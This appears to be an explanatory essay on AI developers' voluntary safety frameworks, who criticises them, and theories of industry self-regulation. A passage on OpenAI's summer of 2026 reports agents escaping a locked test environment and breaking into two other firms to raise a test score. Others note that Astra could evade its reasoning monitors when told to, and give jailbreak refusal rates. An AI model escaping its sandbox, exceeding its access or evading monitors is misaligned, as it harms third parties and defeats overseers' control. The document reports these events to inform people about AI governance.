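# How AI companies' voluntary safety commitments take up outside criticism

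## Voluntary commitments, their critics, and how influence can be shown

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by an AI developer that no law required it to make. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others have made many such commitments about how they will test their models, what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and which outsiders they will let carry out checks. Much of this is self-regulation, in which companies, alone or together, write the rules for their own conduct, apply them and check the results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

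AI companies revise their voluntary safety commitments. Researchers, campaigners and the companies' own employees push for stricter ones, while other critics complain that safety rules already go too far. When a revision resembles something a critic asked for, the critic may well claim credit, sometimes correctly.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

The most detailed of these promises are the frontier safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which sorts the frameworks' contents into nine elements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a stake in the subject because it says it introduced the idea of such frameworks.

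| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a halt | 9 of 12 |
| Full elicitation | How testers will draw out the most a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Weight security | How it will stop thieves from copying the trained model | 11 |
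| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of a model in service | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies wrote down a way to change the policy, and eight wrote down conditions for stopping development. These conditions vary in firmness. Meta stated that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. NVIDIA referred only to mechanisms for pausing "when necessary". xAI used numbers, which critics often ask for, but one of its conditions for release was very easy to meet. It required only that a model give dishonest answers less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK.

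OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how the parts work in sequence. The company's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after early tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

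In further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Known flaws may have appeared in a model's training data, so OpenAI built 20 new tests from flaws in V8, a piece of browser software, that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two undisclosed flaws in the process. Experts then tried it against a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a single file. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

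That finding required the company to have stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick a model into exceeding its limits, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, and it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

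Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation about release, top management approves or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework sets no figure for this. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards met the standard and released Astra on 3 September. The same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could still sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to.

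Outsiders took part in this as testers. OpenAI set the threshold, interpreted the results and made the decision. Much of the criticism in the following sections concerns one of these powers.

### The main commitments from 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven US developers, OpenAI among them, give the White House a set of voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy.
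- December 2023: OpenAI follows with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit and promise to publish frameworks. Four more join later.
- April to September 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind bring out new or revised frameworks, in that order, by the dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).
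- First half of 2026: Anthropic moves to version 3 of its policy; the edition in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.1.
- May 2026: OpenAI (2026) adds a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to new rules in California and the European Union.
- September 2026: Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.
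- November 2026: OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage from research to public release.

### Who the critics are and what they want

Researchers on catastrophic risk mostly accept safety frameworks but want them to be binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field, but the commitments are too vague to be of much use for holding anyone to account. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks for much the same changes in its *AI Safety Index* (2026): measurable thresholds, independent audits, and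 an end to the power of OpenAI's management to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

People who study present harms and rights complain instead that the frameworks cover the wrong things, or too few. They barely address bias, privacy or copyright. In METR's list of the dangers each company tracks, biological weapons and cyberattacks appear repeatedly, while only Cohere and NVIDIA mention unlawful discrimination. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, saying it would no longer test models for it before release and would rely instead on terms of use and later monitoring. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, objected that the danger falls on children, people with few digital skills and citizens of authoritarian states, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune.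 Another researcher, speaking anonymously, found the move reasonable because such effects are hard to measure before a model is in use.

Better tests do not satisfy campaigners who want the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, to slow or stop. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reports that more than 850 public figures signed a statement calling for this. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the camps overlap.

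Company employees have inside knowledge that other critics lack, and they risk their jobs by speaking out. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government, rather than their employers, to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. This is a milder request than the campaigners'. Former staff can be blunter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments when its 2025 framework dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use).

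Other critics think that safety rules are excessive, or that they protect the leading companies. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary from October 2026, argued that large developers campaign for safety rules because only they can afford to comply. That would be regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has also described the safety campaign as a moat against competitors. The same commentary criticized the White House accord for asking less than its signatories had demanded in public, so a critic can consider one pledge both too weak and self-serving.

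Critics who disagree about most things sometimes make similar demands. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the US government kept its rules for frontier models private. In September, a coalition of civil society groups also asked for the rules to be published, so that Congress could use them in drafting limits on frontier AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

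### What form did the demand take once the company adopted it?

A company can take up a critic's demand in full, narrow it, defer it or refuse it. It can also adopt the demand and later withdraw it, as happened with promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a red line, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. OpenAI has so far effectively refused to remove management's power to override its safety advisers. That power was in its 2025 framework, and the institute was still asking for its removal a year later.

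The White House accord partly meets the demand for outside audits. Companies are to have an independent external auditor, but the text doesn't specify who picks the auditor or which standards apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) pointed out. The signatories put off turning voluntary practices into legal duties. They agreed that doing so may eventually make sense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

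### What did it cost the company?

A company can grant a trivial demand in full without giving anything up. The cost test is therefore whether an adopted demand reduces the company's revenue, delays a model, or gives an outsider a decision the company used to make.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 meets one test of influence, which is whether a company delays its work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July the company revealed its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest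 models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also added monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company gave up time and computing power, but it chose when to stop and when to restart, and no outsider gained a say in either decision.

Lost revenue is rarer. Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract when it refused unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. By contrast, if *Incumbent Advantage* is right that every signatory of the White House accord already ran the controls the accord describes, signing required almost nothing of them. The test shows how far a company moved from what it would have found convenient. It doesn't measure safety, because a cheap precaution can prevent more harm than an expensive one.

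### Did the critic cause the change?

Evidence of influence comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. Timing: the change followed the criticism.
2. Wording: the new text matches what the critic proposed.
3. Credit: the company or an insider names the critic as a cause.
4. Comparison: another case shows what would have happened without the critic.

When a commitment follows criticism, the timing alone is weak evidence that the criticism caused it. In an invented example, a campaign group publishes a report in March urging a developer called Larkfield to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release. In June, Larkfield announces that it will let outside testers in, and the group claims credit. But Larkfield's safety team had put outside testing in its plan the previous November, its main rival had announced the same thing in April, and a state legislature was about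 to vote on a bill that would have required it. Any one of these could have led Larkfield to make the same announcement in June if the group had never existed.

Better evidence would help distinguish between these explanations. If Larkfield's new policy contains the group's figure of 30 days, and neither the November plan nor the bill had a figure, then the group probably shaped that detail, though perhaps not the decision to admit testers at all. If a former manager recalls that the report changed the chief executive's mind, the case for the group's influence is stronger, provided that she has no reason to flatter the group. The best evidence would come from a second developer that faced the same rival and the same bill but no campaign. If that developer kept testers out, that would suggest the campaign caused Larkfield to admit them. (The group might also have inspired the bill, in which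 case it had influence indirectly.) Real comparisons like this are hard to find, because there are only a dozen or so frontier developers and they all follow the same news.

Companies tend to give outsiders little specific credit. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* thanked "external researchers" without naming any or linking them to a change. OpenAI's first framework was a little more specific and recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. METR's statement that it introduced the idea is specific enough, but METR benefits from it.

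A company's policy change can follow a critic's recommendation and resemble its wording without being a response to it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use began, rather than afterwards. By September OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. But OpenAI attributed its tighter controls that summer to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results, and did not mention the institute. Companies have little reason to credit their critics, so the omission does not rule out the institute's influence, but the break-in alone would be enough to explain the change.

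The delay of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, has even more possible explanations. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the delay on 28 September 2026, a week after pausing training of its most advanced models and a day before technology executives were due at the White House, while people across the industry were calling for a slowdown. The article also gives OpenAI's own reason, quoting its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is the only explanation supported by direct testimony, and Jain was speaking for the company.

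## Why companies answer criticism with voluntary rules

AI developers have often responded to criticism by writing rules for themselves rather than ignoring it, arguing back, or waiting to see whether a legislature acts. Their critics may have persuaded them, but sociologists and economists who studied dams, schools and chemical plants found less flattering explanations for such behaviour decades before anyone wrote an AI safety framework. These explanations conflict in places, so evidence about AI companies can favour one over another.

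### Bringing critics inside

The idea of co-optation comes from Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming. Selznick used the word for bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to ward off a threat to the organisation.

In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible role and some of the administrative work but keeps the power, as the agency did with local farmers' associations. In informal co-optation, the organisation yields real influence to a group strong enough to hurt it, usually without announcing it. The agency left its farm programme largely to the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful farmers' lobby. These groups steered the programme towards better-off farmers and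 pushed the agency to stop buying wide belts of public land around its reservoirs.

In Selznick's main case of co-optation, the agency gave up part of its own policy, though people now use "co-opted" mostly for critics who have sold out. His account implies that AI companies will set up advisory boards and consultations they can end at will, and will make quieter, more substantial concessions to anyone who can do them serious damage, such as a large investor or a group of senior researchers who might leave.

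### Rules for show, and criticism as raw material

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why schools, hospitals and firms have such similar departments and procedures when their work differs so much. They argued that organisations adopt the structures society expects of a respectable organisation, whether or not these help with the work. Following every procedure exactly would often get in the way, so managers let daily practice depart from policy, keep goals vague and avoid close inspection, a pattern known as decoupling. This can happen without cynicism, since everyone involved may assume in good faith that somebody else is applying the policy.

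On this account, safety frameworks should spread from company to company with much the same headings, and companies should resist inspection more than new wording. All twelve frameworks that METR compared have a section on accountability, which is consistent with decoupling but also with companies copying a sensible idea. The direct way to look for decoupling is to compare promises with conduct, as researchers have since done for some of the AI pledges.

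Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello argued in *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999) that capitalism depends on criticism, because people need moral reasons to commit to it and critics supply new ones. They compared French management books from the 1960s and the 1990s. After the strikes of 1968, workers and students demanded both more security and more freedom at work. Employers first conceded on pay and security, then from the mid-1970s responded to the demand for freedom by reorganising work around flexible teams and projects. Employees gained autonomy but lost much of their job security, and the unions that had defended it grew weaker.

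An AI company that absorbed criticism in this way would adopt the criticisms it could turn into a better product or a reason to trust the company, and leave aside those that called for less growth. The argument that careful companies should build AI first because it is dangerous turns a criticism of the industry into a reason to invest in part of it. This theory is weak because almost anything a company adopts can count as absorption. It can be tested only when one critic makes several demands and the company chooses among them.

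Critics use the term "ethics washing" to accuse companies of publishing ethical principles to avoid binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in 2019 about a European Commission expert group he sat on. He had helped draft "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. Members from industry objected to the term, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. Motives are hard to prove from the outside, and Metzinger's account is useful mainly because he could compare the drafts. In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against the opposite error, "ethics bashing", which treats all moral reasoning inside companies as public relations.

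### Offering just enough to prevent a law

Economists have been more exact about when companies will volunteer and how much. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that first choose how far to restrain themselves, after which the public decides whether to bear the cost of organising for a law. Companies can prevent that organising by restraining themselves enough to leave the public better off. In ordinary models of competition, an established firm instead keeps out a rival by making entry unprofitable.

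Suppose a law would bring 10 units of safety, campaigners have a one-in-two chance of winning it, and a campaign costs them 3 units. If a company already offers *s* units voluntarily, the law would add only 10 − *s*. The campaigners go ahead only if

0.5 × (10 − *s*) > 3

An offer of 4 makes campaigning no better than accepting, so the campaign stops even though the offer falls short of the law. In general, if *p* is the campaign's chance of success and *c* is its cost, the smallest offer that stops it is 10 − *c*/*p*.

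| Situation | Chance of winning | Cost of campaigning | Smallest offer that stops the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A public incident makes it easy to recruit support | 1 in 2 | 1 | 8 |
| A sympathetic legislature is elected | 3 in 4 | 3 | 6 |
| A hostile legislature is elected | 3 in 10 | 3 | 0 |

The campaigners are content with the offer of 4 units because campaigning would have brought them 5 on average but cost them 3. But people who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign get 4 units instead of an average of 5. A bargain that satisfies a company's critics can therefore leave the wider public less safe. Maxwell and colleagues also derived conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off once the costs of political influence are counted.

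An incident doesn't always produce a better offer, though. Suppose each unit of safety costs the company 1, whether it acts voluntarily or under a law. Before the incident, it pays 4 to avoid an expected cost of 5. Afterward, it would have to pay 8 to avoid the same expected cost, so it would rather risk legislation. Leaving lobbying costs aside, it offers 8 only if the law would cost it more than 16, perhaps because the law is rigid or gives an outsider the final say over releases. Companies that care most about keeping the final say should make the most generous offers when the threat of legislation is serious.

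The restraint in the model is also harder to reverse than most AI pledges. An AI company can edit a policy in an afternoon, which is easier than undoing the refit of a chemical plant. The company has a reason to weaken its policy once campaigners disband, unless they can regroup as easily as before.

Maxwell and colleagues found that US firms cut their toxic releases when membership of conservation groups rose, which they took as a measure of the threat of regulation. The finding supports the model, but groups with more members can do more than lobby. Innes and Sam (2008) list several rival motives for voluntary pollution cuts. Companies may want to avoid boycotts, future lawsuits or frequent inspections, or to encourage stricter standards that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Critics of the leading AI companies alleged this last motive in 2026.

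Pressure from campaign groups can lead companies to regulate themselves even when there is no prospect of a law. *Morally Motivated Self-Regulation* models a case in which some people care about the harm for moral reasons. In the model, social pressure from campaigners extends self-regulation by discouraging companies from leaving the effort to others.

Government-brokered pledges may have another origin. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that officials sometimes turn to them because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. If so, these pledges should appear when a law is unlikely, whereas pledges that companies make to prevent a law should appear when one is likely.

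### The chemical industry's experience

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that such codes arise in industries that citizens and officials consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

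Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, such as programmes to reduce waste, but members chose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. At the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

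They used official emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with non-members, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then calculated whether each facility released more or less than expected for its size and type of production. Companies that released more than expected were more likely to be members, and so were companies with well-known names.

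Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry in this period, but after 1990 non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2. In some of the statistical models, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. That difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, so their firmest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. Members' slower improvement may also reflect more honest reporting, or easy cuts they had already made.

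Together with the evidence on conservation groups, this suggests that outside pressure reduced pollution while the industry's badge added little. King and Lenox also suggested that the programme may have helped mostly by drawing attention to companies without the badge. They described how a shared code can act as a smokescreen. If every company has the same policy, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, and the careless ones have the most to gain from joining. The same could happen with AI frameworks, though there are so few frontier developers that outsiders can examine each one separately.

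The code did become stricter. In 2002 an industry representative answered the study's findings by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. That is better evidence of influence than timing alone, though King is an interested party. But the original study had noted that the programme was already moving towards outside verification, and that industry leaders had admitted in 1998 that they were disappointed with it. The research may have sped up a change that others had begun.

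Outsiders had less success as participants. *Environmental Ethics*, a critical personal essay, records that the programme abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006. This fits Selznick's concept of formal co-optation. The trade journalist Nick Basta viewed the whole history more favourably. He thought that, even if the industry had begun by defending itself against regulation, the mandatory compliance and audits that followed were remarkable.

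### When promises become more than symbolic

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which companies keep such promises. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to look for and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

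These findings complicate the view that self-regulation needs sanctions. Managers may take their commitments seriously if they volunteer freely and inspectors still visit, but may do only the minimum if they volunteer to escape a penalty. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

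In a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. They found strong evidence of both effects at facilities with clean records, and none at facilities with bad ones. A promise was therefore informative mainly when outsiders already had some reason to believe the company.

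### Nuclear power and aviation

The best-known success of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US electricity companies founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the head of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calling the institute's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

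Nuclear operators accept this for reasons that most industries lack. They believe that one serious accident would ruin them all. Reddy explains that US law adds a financial reason, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to help pay for a major accident at anybody's plant. Insurers use the institute's standards in deciding whom to cover and at what price. The institute also has the backing of a regulator that can close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its own findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Utilities also faced less competition than chemical companies, so careful utilities did not lose their customers to careless ones.

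Newcomers feel these pressures less. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors was also in the institute's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said they might join later, and one said it was too early to commit without knowing how the government would oversee small reactors. Meanwhile, the commission's head has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. If the newcomers stay out of the institute's programme, some reactors could get less oversight from both the institute and the government.

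Aviation shows how a regulator can make it safe for people to be open about mistakes. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997, airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators study such data together. The team says this work, along with new aircraft and regulations, cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

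Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories. They think industry schemes can serve an important function in AI, and they made two recommendations to national regulators and five to industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. They chose the two industries because consortia had been key to making them safer, so these cases can show how self-regulation works at its best but not how often it works. Self-regulation may not work, as the chemical industry's experience shows.

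### A race in which promises bind

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines sanctions using a mathematical model of two developers racing for a large prize. Each developer can work safely, which costs money, at speed 1, or unsafely, which is free, at a higher speed *s*. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. If the winner worked unsafely, a disaster wipes out its winnings with probability *r*.

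When the prize is much larger than any income earned along the way, and its average per round of work is counted as 1, two safe developers get ½ each and two unsafe ones get ½ × *s* × (1 − *r*) each. Developers therefore do better if both work safely than if both work unsafely, as long as *s* × (1 − *r*) is less than 1. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets *s* × (1 − *r*), and the safe one gets almost nothing. Because of this advantage, and because developers in the model copy whoever is doing well, safe work spreads only if 3 × *s* × (1 − *r*) is less than 1.

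If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the two thresholds are risks of 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety unprompted. Between 33% and 78%, both would do better if both worked safely, but both cut corners. Below 33%, both do better by rushing.

Punishing all unsafe work would reduce corner-cutting at medium risk, but it could also discourage fast work at low risk, where speed is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let developers make a pledge that takes effect only if both agree. If a developer pledges and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to pledge isn't punished, but its rival then works unsafely too. When punishment is efficient, developers mostly refuse to pledge at low risk, keep and enforce pledges across much of the middle range, and would work safely at high risk even without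 a pledge.

The word "voluntary" in the paper's title applies only to joining. Han and colleagues call sanctions essential, and in their main example a severe one cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe rival. If the rival must slow itself by as much in order to punish, some cheats survive. The model also assumes that others notice cheating promptly and that nobody rewrites a pledge halfway through the race. AI companies' own frameworks meet none of these conditions reliably. However, pledges that depend on what competitors do, which critics dislike, look better in light of the model. Conditional safety is part of what makes the model's pledge attractive, since a developer that refuses it gains no head start.

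A larger problem is that the model leaves out harm to the public. In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's winnings and harms no one else, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking. Including the harm to the public would shrink the range in which rushing is beneficial, perhaps to nothing for the most dangerous systems, and would weaken the case against general rules.

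### The case for voluntary rules

A law would not necessarily have been better. Legislators find it hard to write good rules for a technology that even experts don't yet understand. A statute that named the cybersecurity tests of early 2026 would have been out of date by the summer, when OpenAI had to write new ones for Astra. The company had the staff to write them quickly.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a qualified defence from February 2025, Wildeford gives the US National Environmental Policy Act as an example of a law with unintended harms. Congress meant it to protect the environment, but its full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. RAND studied seven security compliance systems in industries including nuclear power and health care, and likewise warned that overly strict security requirements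 for AI could limit innovation and shut out small firms. But it also doubted that self-regulation was adequate under competitive pressure.

Voluntary practice can show which rules are workable before a government makes them compulsory. Airlines' own technical standards later became the basis of official aviation rules, and Wildeford expects company frameworks and government-brokered pledges to develop similarly. A practice may also gain legal force without a new statute, because courts often consider what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. Once most developers test their models for a danger, a developer that skips the test and causes harm will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care, even if it had promised to test only for show.

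The argument from experience holds only if an industry has time to learn and can survive its mistakes, as aviation did for decades. Wildeford points out that AI may meet neither condition, and that companies can drop a promise with few immediate consequences. In 2018, for example, Google promised after employee protests not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford therefore considers voluntary commitments a good start, but thinks stronger measures will soon be necessary.

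### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

- A company tightens its rules as a bill gains support, cites them as a reason to reject the bill, and loosens them after the bill fails. This is what pre-emption predicts. Pledges that appear only after a bill has failed fit Lyon's account of governments settling for what they can get.
- Critics receive advisory posts, funding or access, and criticize the company less, while its decisions stay the same. This points to formal co-optation. If concessions go mainly to people who could seriously damage the company, and it says little about them, informal co-optation is more likely.
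- The text of a policy changes, but budgets, staffing and release dates do not, and the company resists inspection. This is decoupling.
- From one critic's list, a company adopts the demands that improve its products or reputation and leaves out those that would limit its growth. Boltanski and Chiapello would expect this.
- A company keeps an expensive rule when no law is pending and few people are paying attention. Persuasion explains this better than any of the other theories. Support for a binding law is weaker evidence of persuasion, because a large company may want the law to burden its smaller rivals. It counts for more if the law would cost the company more than it costs them.

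## How outside researchers helped write the safety frameworks

Most frontier safety frameworks derive from a proposal by ARC Evals, a small research group that tested whether AI models could act dangerously on their own. The group was part of the Alignment Research Center, which former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded. In December 2023, ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit called METR.

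METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023) asked each developer to name the abilities that its current protections could not safely handle, test for early signs of them, and pause if they appeared before the protections had improved. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, the developer could not release it or even use it internally without safeguards that reliably stopped users from getting this help. The developer would also have to stop building models with the same ability unless its security was strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model.

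METR wanted the proposal to suit people who disagreed about the danger. Development would halt if tests found a dangerous ability, which addressed the concerns of people who feared a catastrophe, while people who thought that fear premature would expect the tests to find nothing and development to continue. The proposal depends on good tests, and METR admitted that researchers might not be able to build ones that caught the danger reliably without constant false alarms.

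### Who credited whom

Anthropic's acknowledgements suggest that its policy drew on the work of ARC Evals (now METR), even though the policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own proposal. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "designed in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy also uses ARC Evals' name for such documents and includes a test of autonomous replication (a model's ability to gather resources and copy itself) that the group helped to develop. Anthropic gained something from its association with a respected evaluator, but such specific credit is rare.

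There is less evidence that outside researchers shaped OpenAI's framework. The first version acknowledged other organisations' Responsible Scaling Policies, with a link to ARC Evals' proposal. OpenAI also listed "autonomous replication, adaptation" among the abilities it would track, which is nearly the phrase ARC Evals used. OpenAI knew the group's work first-hand, because ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for this ability before the model's release in March 2023.

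Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, thanked METR for its expertise and cited the 2023 proposal, along with British government guidance and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind (2024) said the framework drew on both the company's own research on dangerous abilities and an "emerging approach" elsewhere. METR was one of several contributors, though the contributors overlapped. Christiano co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper led by DeepMind researchers that had already proposed early warning tests.

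By March 2025, METR had counted twelve developers with such policies. Nine had published theirs after the Seoul commitments of May 2024, so government pressure explains the spread at least as well as METR's arguments do. Companies also copied each other. Naver, a South Korean internet company, used the same two figures as Google DeepMind's framework when it promised to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold.

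No real comparison shows what companies would have done without METR, then called ARC Evals. The closest is the White House commitments of July 2023, in which developers agreed to test models for several dangers, including self-replication, but did not say what results would make them stop. Anthropic's policy specified such results two months later. Conditions for stopping are therefore the part of the frameworks most plausibly due to METR. Companies might well have published some kind of testing policy anyway.

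### What the companies kept

The first policies of the three companies followed METR's outline, with large differences in firmness.

| Element | METR's proposal | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Specific signs that further scaling is unsafe | A detailed next safety level, with higher ones to follow | Four levels of risk in each of four areas | Critical levels of ability in four areas |
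| Tests | Early enough to give warning | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold rise in effective compute | An aim of every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Halting | A pause until protections catch up | A pause in training until safeguards are ready | No release above medium risk and no further development above high, counting safeguards | A hold, or "additional protocols" |
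| Outside checks | Ways for outsiders to verify and criticise | Publication of test results where possible | Audits at times that OpenAI chooses | A promise to explore the question |
| Who decides | The developer | The company, with board approval for changes to the policy | The chief executive or a delegate, unless the board overrules | No one named |

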